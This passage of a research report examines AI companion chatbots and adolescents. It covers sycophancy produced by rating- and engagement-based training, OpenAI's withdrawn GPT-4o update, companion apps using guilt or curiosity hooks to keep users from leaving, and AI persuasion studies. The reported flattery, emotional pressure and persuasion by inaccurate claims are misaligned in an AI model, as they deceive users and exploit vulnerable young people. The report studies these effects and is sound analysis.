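Attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed, describes how young children keep close to a few caregivers, go to them when frightened and explore more boldly when they are near. If a caregiver reliably responds to distress, the child comes to expect comfort and forms what psychologists call a secure attachment.

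Haidt warns that a small child may attach to a responsive AI toy at the parents' expense, and attachment theory supports him on the importance of responsiveness. But a toy can't pick up a crying two-year-old, and children usually form their first attachments before they can hold a conversation. They can also attach to two parents and a grandmother without one bond cancelling another.

A milder version of the worry is easier to accept, that a four-year-old with good parents might tell her troubles to an AI toy and not to them. Emily Goodacre, a Cambridge researcher, raises this possibility in the university's account of a study of an AI toy and children up to the age of five.

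Goodacre and her colleague Jenny Gibson filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing for the first time with Gabbo, a soft toy with a built-in chatbot. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent. Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this may be just vivid imagination. One early-years worker worried about children bonding with a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

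Gabbo was much less attentive than the toy Haidt imagines, whose attention is endless. It mistook parents' voices for the child's and ignored interruptions, which visibly frustrated several children. When a three-year-old said he was sad, it misheard him, called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open it. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines. *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (UW News, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller session at the University of Washington, where eight children's initial curiosity gave way to frustration and antipathy.

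These toys failed children by responding badly, whereas Haidt fears a toy that responds too well. Better speech recognition and models will probably fix many of these problems, which will make his fear more relevant. Sessions with an unfamiliar toy cannot show whether children would become attached to it over months at home.

Gibson thinks the toy's safeguards went too far when it answered "I love you". In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), she suggests that the toy could call the child's words sweet, explain that it is only a toy and a bot without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug. Kim's experiment did not include this mixture of warmth and honesty. Gibson adds that families would need to try such a reply first.

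Parents' own behaviour matters as well. In Brookings' panel discussion *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek described research on how children react when their parents turn to their phones. Children notice, try to regain the parent's attention and then start throwing things. If toys take the place of busy parents, part of the remedy may be for parents to put their phones down. Hirsh-Pasek also fears that AI toys could "derail" development by passing for social partners, but she said the impact was not yet known and that a study of whether the toys fool children was under way.

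Hardly any researchers have collected the data needed to test Haidt's claim. They would have to follow families from before a toy arrives and record whether the children later turn to their parents less when they are upset. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases and found only seven studies covering children aged five and under, which dealt mainly with AI literacy, toy design and what the toys were like to use. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, and that only 5.26% of them, which would be two out of 38, explored effects on relationships and attachment.

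## How chatbots are built to keep people talking

In Kim's experiment, two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the chatbot that claimed to care about them. Companies collect preferences like these from millions of users. They use ratings to train the model, then test finished versions to see which keeps people talking or brings them back.

### Training on ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a newly trained language model into ChatGPT. Developers first train it on good answers from people or other models. They then let it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

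People can't score every answer themselves, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what people would choose. Raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

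One way to train a chatbot is to score its answers and use a formula to predict which one people will pick. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked, and if one leads by a point, its chance is 73%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta uses this method for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The formula accounts for which answer people picked but not why, so if they picked it because it flattered them, training will make the chatbot more flattering.

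Researchers have therefore usually blamed ratings for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when what it says is untrue or bad for the user. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that ratings are only part of the explanation.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of people's choices between pairs of answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. In the collection with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Raters often favoured agreement most where the user was right. But in one collection, gathered from ordinary users of a public website, the gap grew to 23 percentage points when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. A teenager's one-sided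 account of a quarrel could easily contain such a claim. Meta, which has an interest in the answer, conducted the research, but others can check the public data.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. After training on example answers but before preference tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' taste for flattery. However, larger commercial models that had already been tuned on preferences wrote many of those examples, so ratings may have caused some of the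 sycophancy indirectly.

Developers can also make a chatbot flattering without intending to. Bhattacharjee's team asked an AI model to write grading rules for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained under rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% under rules that emphasised their opposites. The effect is modest, even though the team had picked values likely to produce it.

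### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy involved ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

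Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

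This is OpenAI's own early explanation, and nobody outside the company can rerun the training to check it. It is still credible, since OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that users' approval had misled it. Yang's results don't contradict it, because a person who presses thumbs-up is usually judging an answer about their own life, and may enjoy flattery more than a paid rater judging answers to a stranger.

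### How sycophantic chatbots were in 2026

The problem continued after the withdrawal. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four chatbots with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Three of the tests used 1,000 posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and recorded whether each chatbot validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's version of events. The fourth presented 1,000 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a chatbot cleared both parties.

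They put the same questions to the consumer websites and to the interfaces companies provide for software developers. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four tests.

| Chatbot | Consumer website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

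Researchers nearly always use the developer interface because it is easier to automate, so they have probably underestimated how much sycophancy the public encounters. Klem and Peters suspect that hidden instructions meant to make the consumer versions warmer also make them more sycophantic, but they could not identify the cause in their study.

Validating someone's feelings or criticising them gently can be right even when they have behaved badly, so these percentages do not mean that ChatGPT gave bad advice four times in five. Clearing both sides of the same quarrel is harder to excuse, and ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the developer interface. If two boys fell out and each asked it for a verdict, it might tell both that they had done nothing wrong. DeepSeek cleared both sides less often on its website (43% of conflicts) than through the developer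 interface (82%). The study covered single questions to general-purpose chatbots, so it can't show how an AI companion behaves after months of conversation.

### Tuning for longer conversations

People can like a chatbot and still not return to it, so companies also measure engagement directly (how much, how often and how long people use the product). One common measure is retention, the share of users who return after a set time, such as a day or a month.

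Chai Research, which makes the companion app CHAI, published an early account of how to optimise for engagement, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a reward model to score replies using users' behaviour instead of human ratings. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it. For each message, the app generated several possible replies, four in the first tests, and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

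Meta did something similar on a larger scale. Nie and colleagues say their goal was to increase the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Most of their reward signal came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were, because users' behaviour was too erratic to rely on. But they also chose training examples partly by predicting whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions did better than the baseline in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

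### Two replies to a lonely teenager

The choice of score can change which reply a user receives. In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old girl writes late one evening that nobody sat with her at lunch. The app generates two replies and has to send one.

Reply A tells her that her classmates don't deserve her and asks her to describe everything that happened. Reply B says that this sounds lonely, asks who she used to get on with, and suggests messaging that girl tonight.

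Suppose the company's model predicts an 80% chance that she will answer A and then stay for 25 minutes on average. For B, it predicts a 50% chance and 12 minutes, because she may go off to write to her old friend. The expected further minutes are:

- A: 0.8 × 25 = 20
- B: 0.5 × 12 = 6

An app that maximises minutes sends A. Now suppose the company asks her a month later how much the conversation helped, from 0 to 10. After A, she would give it a 5. After B, there is a 40% chance that the friendship revives and she gives it a 9, and a 60% chance that nothing comes of it and she gives it a 5. The expected ratings are:

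- A: 5
- B: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6

B is better by her own later judgement. The company could combine the two scores, but B scores 14 minutes lower than A and 1.6 rating points higher. The app would still send A unless the company valued each rating point at more than 14 / 1.6 = 8.75 minutes.

With other numbers, the two scores could agree. The girl might return the next day to say that her friend had answered, and a company that measured next-day retention might then prefer B. The later rating is also flawed, since many users would never fill it in and some would misremember the conversation. But a company knows the minutes by midnight and has to wait a month for the rating, so minutes are much more convenient to optimise, even for a company that means well.

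### Memory, personas and other reasons to return

Memory and personas make a particular companion hard to replace. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* examines 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. It links attachment partly to memory, which makes separate conversations feel like a shared history, and partly to role-play with a recognisable character. Some users felt guilt or grief over a companion even though they knew it was artificial. Users who leave also lose that shared history, so they can come to depend on the company's subscriptions and decisions about the model as well as on the character. People who post about overreliance are not typical users, and the classifier could not verify anyone's age.

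Memory can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee's team put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so memory need not make a model much more sycophantic. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. OpenAI says that memory made ChatGPT more sycophantic in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a general effect.

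Makers can add other features that give people a reason to return. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app, so a boy with nothing to say may still open it to keep his streak. An unprompted message from a character reminds him of the app when he is thinking about something else. Voice chat lets him talk while walking home or lying in the dark. A company can measure the effect of such a feature by giving it to half its users for a week, but independent evidence on how these features affect adolescents is hard to find.

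### When users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A goodbye gives the software a chance to respond before the user leaves.

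The team had an AI model pose as a user of six popular companion apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure | Showed adverts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
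| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| CHAI | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and falls to 31% when the app is included. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back.

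To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly assigned reply, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| The companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
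| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 | 3.60 |

The study's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages. The figure is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply extended the conversation by 82 seconds, which is little for one evening but could add up if it happened every night.

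The reasons people stayed are more troubling than how long they stayed. The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while several of the cruder replies angered people, who wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of these replies. Of 250 people who kept writing after a pressuring reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

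In another experiment, people said how they would react to an app that replied in these ways. Claims of neediness and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not. The hint, which is the most effective tactic, is therefore also the least likely to drive customers away.

De Freitas and colleagues call these replies emotional manipulation, a label that needs separate justification. They tested only adults and say that the effect on adolescents still needs study. They also don't know how the replies arise. A company may have written instructions for them, or tuning for engagement may have favoured them. Users also write many of the characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may be imitating fiction. CHAI scored low even though its maker had openly tuned the app for longer conversations two years earlier, which counts against a simple link between engagement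 tuning and these replies. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them.

### Whether companies profit from longer conversations

A company that earns its money from subscriptions profits from longer chats only if they bring in more through renewals than they cost in computing. In an invented example, a subscription costs $10 a month, each minute of chat costs the company one cent, and a user chats for ten minutes a day. The company keeps about $7 a month after computing costs. If she has an 80% chance of renewing each month, she stays for five months on average, and the company keeps about $35 in total.

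If she chats for 15 minutes a day instead, the company keeps only $5.50 a month. If her chance of renewing stays the same, it earns $27.50 in total, less than it would from shorter chats. But if the longer chats make her more attached and the chance of renewal rises to 90%, she stays for ten months and the company earns $55. A subscription company therefore has reason to encourage attachment that leads to renewal and to limit chat time that doesn't. Many companion makers also sell adverts or in-app purchases, so these incentives differ between apps.

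OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It also told Levy that the chatbot reminds people to take a break after extended use. A company that cared only about how long people used its product would probably not add these reminders, but they help only if people heed them.

People may also return because a chatbot helps them. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) defend engagement on these grounds in *SAGE*. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Over eight rounds, they rewrote Ash's hidden instructions and tested the new versions on users for about two days each. They first rejected any version that did worse on safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one that brought the most users back the next day. After correcting for lucky results, they found that next-day retention had risen by about 13%.

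Zhu and colleagues chose retention because software records it automatically, while many users never complete questionnaires about their symptoms. They add that an app can't help people who don't return, and that people who used Ash more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. This is a reasonable defence, but that association, like the correlations for social media, doesn't show cause. People who were already recovering may have had more energy to keep using the app. The experiments on goodbyes also show that people can engage more without enjoying it more, so a company needs another measure to know whether the extra use benefits the user.

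Outsiders can test a chatbot's replies, as De Freitas and Klem did, but they can't see how much weight the company gave to users' approval, which other versions it rejected, or whether it noticed that replies to goodbyes kept people online. Yang's team could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers of three small models had published each stage. For the large commercial chatbots, researchers would need the companies' records of their reward signals and A/B tests. To judge the effect on minors, they would also need those results broken down by age, along with the hours the heaviest users spend.

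## Manipulation, persuasion and the susceptibility of adolescents

De Freitas and colleagues described companion apps' pressuring replies to goodbyes as emotional manipulation. Calling influence manipulation condemns it as well as describing it, and the term doesn't fit every chatbot that changes someone's mind, since good teachers also change minds. Haidt's premises 3 and 4 are that companions are unusually skilled at influencing people and that adolescents are especially susceptible. Few parents would worry about either if the influence consisted of sound arguments.

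### Manipulation and its neighbours

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate the differences between rational persuasion, coercion and deception with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she points out that customers shop later on summer evenings, or offers overtime pay, she uses rational persuasion, because she gives the staff reasons and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them, because they understand the choice but have no acceptable alternative. If she makes the threat without the power to carry it out, she deceives them. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without forbidding any or making them much more expensive, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level.

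Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. It steers a person's decision in a way they do not notice and could not easily notice, usually by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. By this definition, nearly all deception is manipulation. A nudge is manipulation only if it is hidden and exploits such a weakness, so a nutrition label is not manipulation.

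In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind it is meant to produce. He holds that beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. On his account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

The accounts disagree about whether influence that everybody can see can be manipulation. When a mother sighs that she will just spend Christmas alone, her son knows she is trying to make him feel guilty. Susser and colleagues say that an open guilt trip is not manipulation, because he can weigh it like any other consideration. Noggle would count it if the guilt is undeserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle wrote and revised in 2026, points out that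 people commonly call nagging and peer pressure manipulation too, though these often involve nothing hidden or false. Some philosophers therefore regard pressure that stops short of coercion as a form of manipulation. Noggle now tries to cover both trickery and pressure by arguing that manipulation works by leading people into mistakes, which may be faulty beliefs or feelings, or choices against their own better judgement.

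Below, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting its weaknesses, not by giving reasons. This definition is closer to Noggle's view and suits adolescents better, since a 13-year-old may recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

### Whether a chatbot can manipulate without intending to

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation requires intent, and nobody has shown that a language model intends anything in the way a person does. This requirement could mean that chatbots never manipulate, but an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this. In the example, an algorithm tests different versions of an online platform and keeps whichever one holds users' attention longest. It may well end up using tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Companies tune chatbots for engagement in much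 the same way.

If manipulation does not require intent, sunshine that puts shoppers in a spending mood might count as manipulating them. If it does, the same sentence can be manipulation when a salesman writes it but not when software trained on salesmen's emails produces it. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, meaning influence that disregards whether its method shows people good reasons. A related view is that the designers were careless, because they did not do enough to stop their system from influencing people in manipulative ways.

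*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses a definition of intent, inspired by criminal law, that does not require an inner life. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The early version of CHAI comes close to meeting the definition, since it learned which replies earlier users had answered and sent the reply most likely to get an answer. It is debatable whether its prediction counts as foresight and whether a high score counts as a benefit. A model that plays a jealous boyfriend only because its training text contained a lot of romantic fiction is much further from meeting the definition, since nothing in its training depended on whether users stayed.

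For a parent or a legislator, the designers' conduct matters more than the software's state of mind. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others merely by being reckless about how they try to get their way. A company that adopts whichever farewell message keeps the most users online, without asking why they stay, fits that description even if no employee wrote one to make users feel guilty. It also has less excuse now that De Freitas and colleagues have published their results, because makers of companion apps know what to look for.

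### Sadness, false claims and secrets from parents

Suppose a companion tells a girl who wants to go to bed that it will be sad if she leaves. No one has shown that the companion can feel sad, so her guilt does not suit the situation, and by Noggle's standard the reply is manipulative. If manipulation has to be hidden, whether the reply is manipulative depends on what she believes. If she thinks the character has feelings, the reply deceives her. If she knows it has none, recognises the guilt trip and stays anyway, Susser and colleagues would say that she acted on a bad reason. But she probably doesn't know whether the company tuned the reply to keep her there, so that part of the influence would still be hidden.

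Whether it is wrong to play on someone's emotions can depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it is not wrong at all in drama, and a girl who has asked an AI companion for a scene with a clingy vampire is getting what she wanted. Once she says goodbye out of character, the scene is over and this excuse no longer applies.

Other software used such tactics before companion apps did. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber messaged drivers who tried to log off, telling them, for example, that they were $10 away from making $330. The sum may have been correct, but the message exploited people's reluctance to stop just short of a goal. A companion that hints it has one more thing to say exploits curiosity in a similar way.

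A companion may also argue persuasively for a false claim. If a boy asks whether he can sleep less before his exams, a chatbot might give him five fluent arguments that four hours a night is enough. If the model has merely reproduced a common error, it has misinformed him but not manipulated him, because he can check the reasons it gave. A person who invented the same arguments to win him over would be deceiving him. The difference depends on what the speaker knows, and this is hard to establish for a language model. Klenk's account is easier to apply, because it depends on whether the developers trained the system to convince people regardless of whether its reasons are good. It would also cover sycophancy if a company rewards the model for agreeing with users regardless of the truth.

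It is harder to judge a chatbot that discourages a child from telling a parent something. It might advise a gay 15-year-old with a violent father to speak to a school counsellor first, and give good reasons. But it might tell a lonely boy that his mother would never understand him as well as it does. That reply flatters him and discourages him from confiding in someone who might notice if later replies became harmful. One useful test is whether the chatbot directs the child to another trusted person or only to itself.

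Parents often can't see how their children use AI companions. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of these companions. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of posts in teenagers' forums but only 5% of posts in parenting forums. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice hours of late-night chatting, and sexual messages if they read the log, but that a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. Only 139 of the posts came from parenting forums, and parents who post there may already be worried, which could explain part of the gap.

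### How well language models persuade adults

Researchers have tested chatbots' persuasive power mostly on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Those who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted their ratings 11.8 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

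A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, a difference of 2.9 points. This is the closest the experiments come to comparing a companion with a social media feed, which consists mostly of prewritten messages. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Personalisation made little difference, adding 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave some models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. The result counts against Haidt and Schmidt's image of a casino with a separate slot machine for every customer. But these models had only a few facts about each participant, much less than an AI companion could learn from a year of private conversations.

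A smaller experiment had seemed to show a larger benefit from personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in May 2025, people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received personal information about them. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher with a personalised GPT-4 than with a human who had no such information. If even odds of 1 to 1 rise by 81.2%, they become 1.812 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of

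1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

With personal information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without it, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive (P = 0.04, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed that value to 0.07. Personalisation may have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish that it did.

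More recent models persuade people better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders, the best of whom were offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
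|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most of the AI models' advantage came from how much they could write. They produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

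Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Whether this is manipulation depends on why making more claims persuades people, which the experiments don't show. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to the listener. In either case the chatbot persuades by giving reasons, even if some of them are false. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and then a chatbot that produces dozens of them exploits a weakness in their judgement.

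Developers can also train a model to be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the participant's mind. CHAI had used essentially the same method to lengthen its conversations. The persuasive effect of a small, freely available model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with that of a much larger commercial model. A small companion company could probably do the same. Among the freely available models, this training also lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

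The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 experiments after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

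A companion might make up for this fading by talking to its user every day. It might also gain influence as the user learns to trust it, though *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for humans. Models with a helpful record persuaded people more often than models with a mixed record, but no more often than models did in the first round, when participants knew nothing about the persuader. People seem to have trusted the models from the start and lost some of that trust when the advice proved unreliable.

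These experiments support the claim that language models can be unusually persuasive, at least when they make long, factual arguments about policy to adults who have agreed to take part. An AI companion usually discusses more personal matters, often in short messages, with someone who may feel close to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. But short messages lack the volume of information that made AI so persuasive in these experiments.

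### Adolescents, peers and rewards

Adolescents may be easier to influence than the adults in these experiments, as premise 4 claims. The European Union's ban on AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age rests on a similar assumption. According to Neugnot-Cerioli's summary of brain research, the usual explanation is that the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion mature earlier than those that restrain impulses and plan ahead. Adolescents can therefore reason well in calm conditions but take more risks when other people's reactions, strong feelings or immediate rewards are involved. She adds that the same sensitivity may help them benefit more than others from well-designed support.

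In 2005, the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg randomly assigned 306 people to make risky decisions either alone or with two others of their own age. People took more risks with peers, and the effect was stronger among those aged 13 to 16 and 18 to 22 than among those aged 24 and over. In 2007, Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan combined questionnaires from more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30. Self-reported resistance to peer influence rose steadily between 14 and 18 and changed little before or after. If resistance to chatbots followed the same course, an age limit of 16 would fall about halfway through the increase.

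Trust in chatbots also seems to fall slightly with age. In Robb and Mann's survey, 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusted information or advice from AI companions quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.147 between age and trust in the relational chatbot among those aged 11 to 15, so age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which middle-school pupils held misconceptions about chatbots, including that they are always right, and pupils who believe this can be misled even by a chatbot that isn't warm.

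### From peers to machines

Adolescents' susceptibility to their peers doesn't show that they are equally susceptible to chatbots. A boy who takes a dare in front of his friends wants their respect, fears their contempt, and knows he will see them again. A chatbot can't invite him to a party or tell his class that he was scared. If peer influence depends on status and belonging, much of it should disappear when he is alone with a chatbot. A chatbot that always took his side might even help him resist his friends.

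An AI companion can offer adolescents approval and affection, which are immediate rewards, and can do so at night when they are upset. If adolescents' judgement suffers mainly in emotional situations, they may be no easier than adults to persuade about taxes, but much easier to persuade to stay up for another hour. An experiment on political opinions could miss this difference even if it included 14-year-olds.

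*Children conform, adults resist* (2018) compared how children and adults respond to social pressure from robots. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after others in the room had given obviously wrong answers. Adults sometimes followed a group of people but resisted a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged 7 to 9 followed the robots, and their share of correct answers fell from 87% when they were alone to 75%. Peer pressure therefore seems to extend to machines for young children, at least with robots in the same room. The experiment did not include adolescents, so it can't show at what age people develop the resistance seen in adults.

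Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among adults who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed). Adolescents have had less time to learn about most subjects, so they might be more susceptible for this reason alone. If so, teaching them about a subject would give them some protection, which it would not do if brain immaturity were the only cause.

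Researchers could easily test whether susceptibility to chatbots changes with age. They could randomly assign 13-year-olds, 17-year-olds and adults to talk to the same chatbot about something harmless, such as school uniforms, and compare how much their opinions changed. To test emotional influence, they could have the chatbot suggest another round of a dull game and record who agreed. Some relevant data may already exist, because the parents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues rated the same two chatbots as their children did. The paper analyses only the adolescents' ratings, but comparing them with the parents' ratings could show whether a warm style raises trust more among adolescents than among their parents.

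## Dependence, loneliness and the displacement of human company

An AI companion could do harm by taking the place of friends, even if it never manipulated anyone. Haidt's premise 5 includes this claim, and researchers have begun to test it, mostly on adults. Their results depend a good deal on what they measured.

### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a chatbot. A boy who spends every Saturday writing a fantasy saga with one is a heavy user, but he may be no worse off than if he had spent the day playing a video game. Attachment is a feeling, such as missing a character or grieving when an update changes its personality. Dependence is use that a person finds hard to stop even though it harms their sleep, school or relationships. A girl who talks to a character for ten minutes a week can be attached to it without being dependent on it.

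Dependence on chatbots has no official diagnosis. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) borrow criteria for it from research on gaming and other behavioural addictions: loss of control, distress, trouble in daily life, and continued use despite the consequences. They cite interviews and similar studies in which adolescents and young adults described lost sleep, relapses and something like withdrawal.

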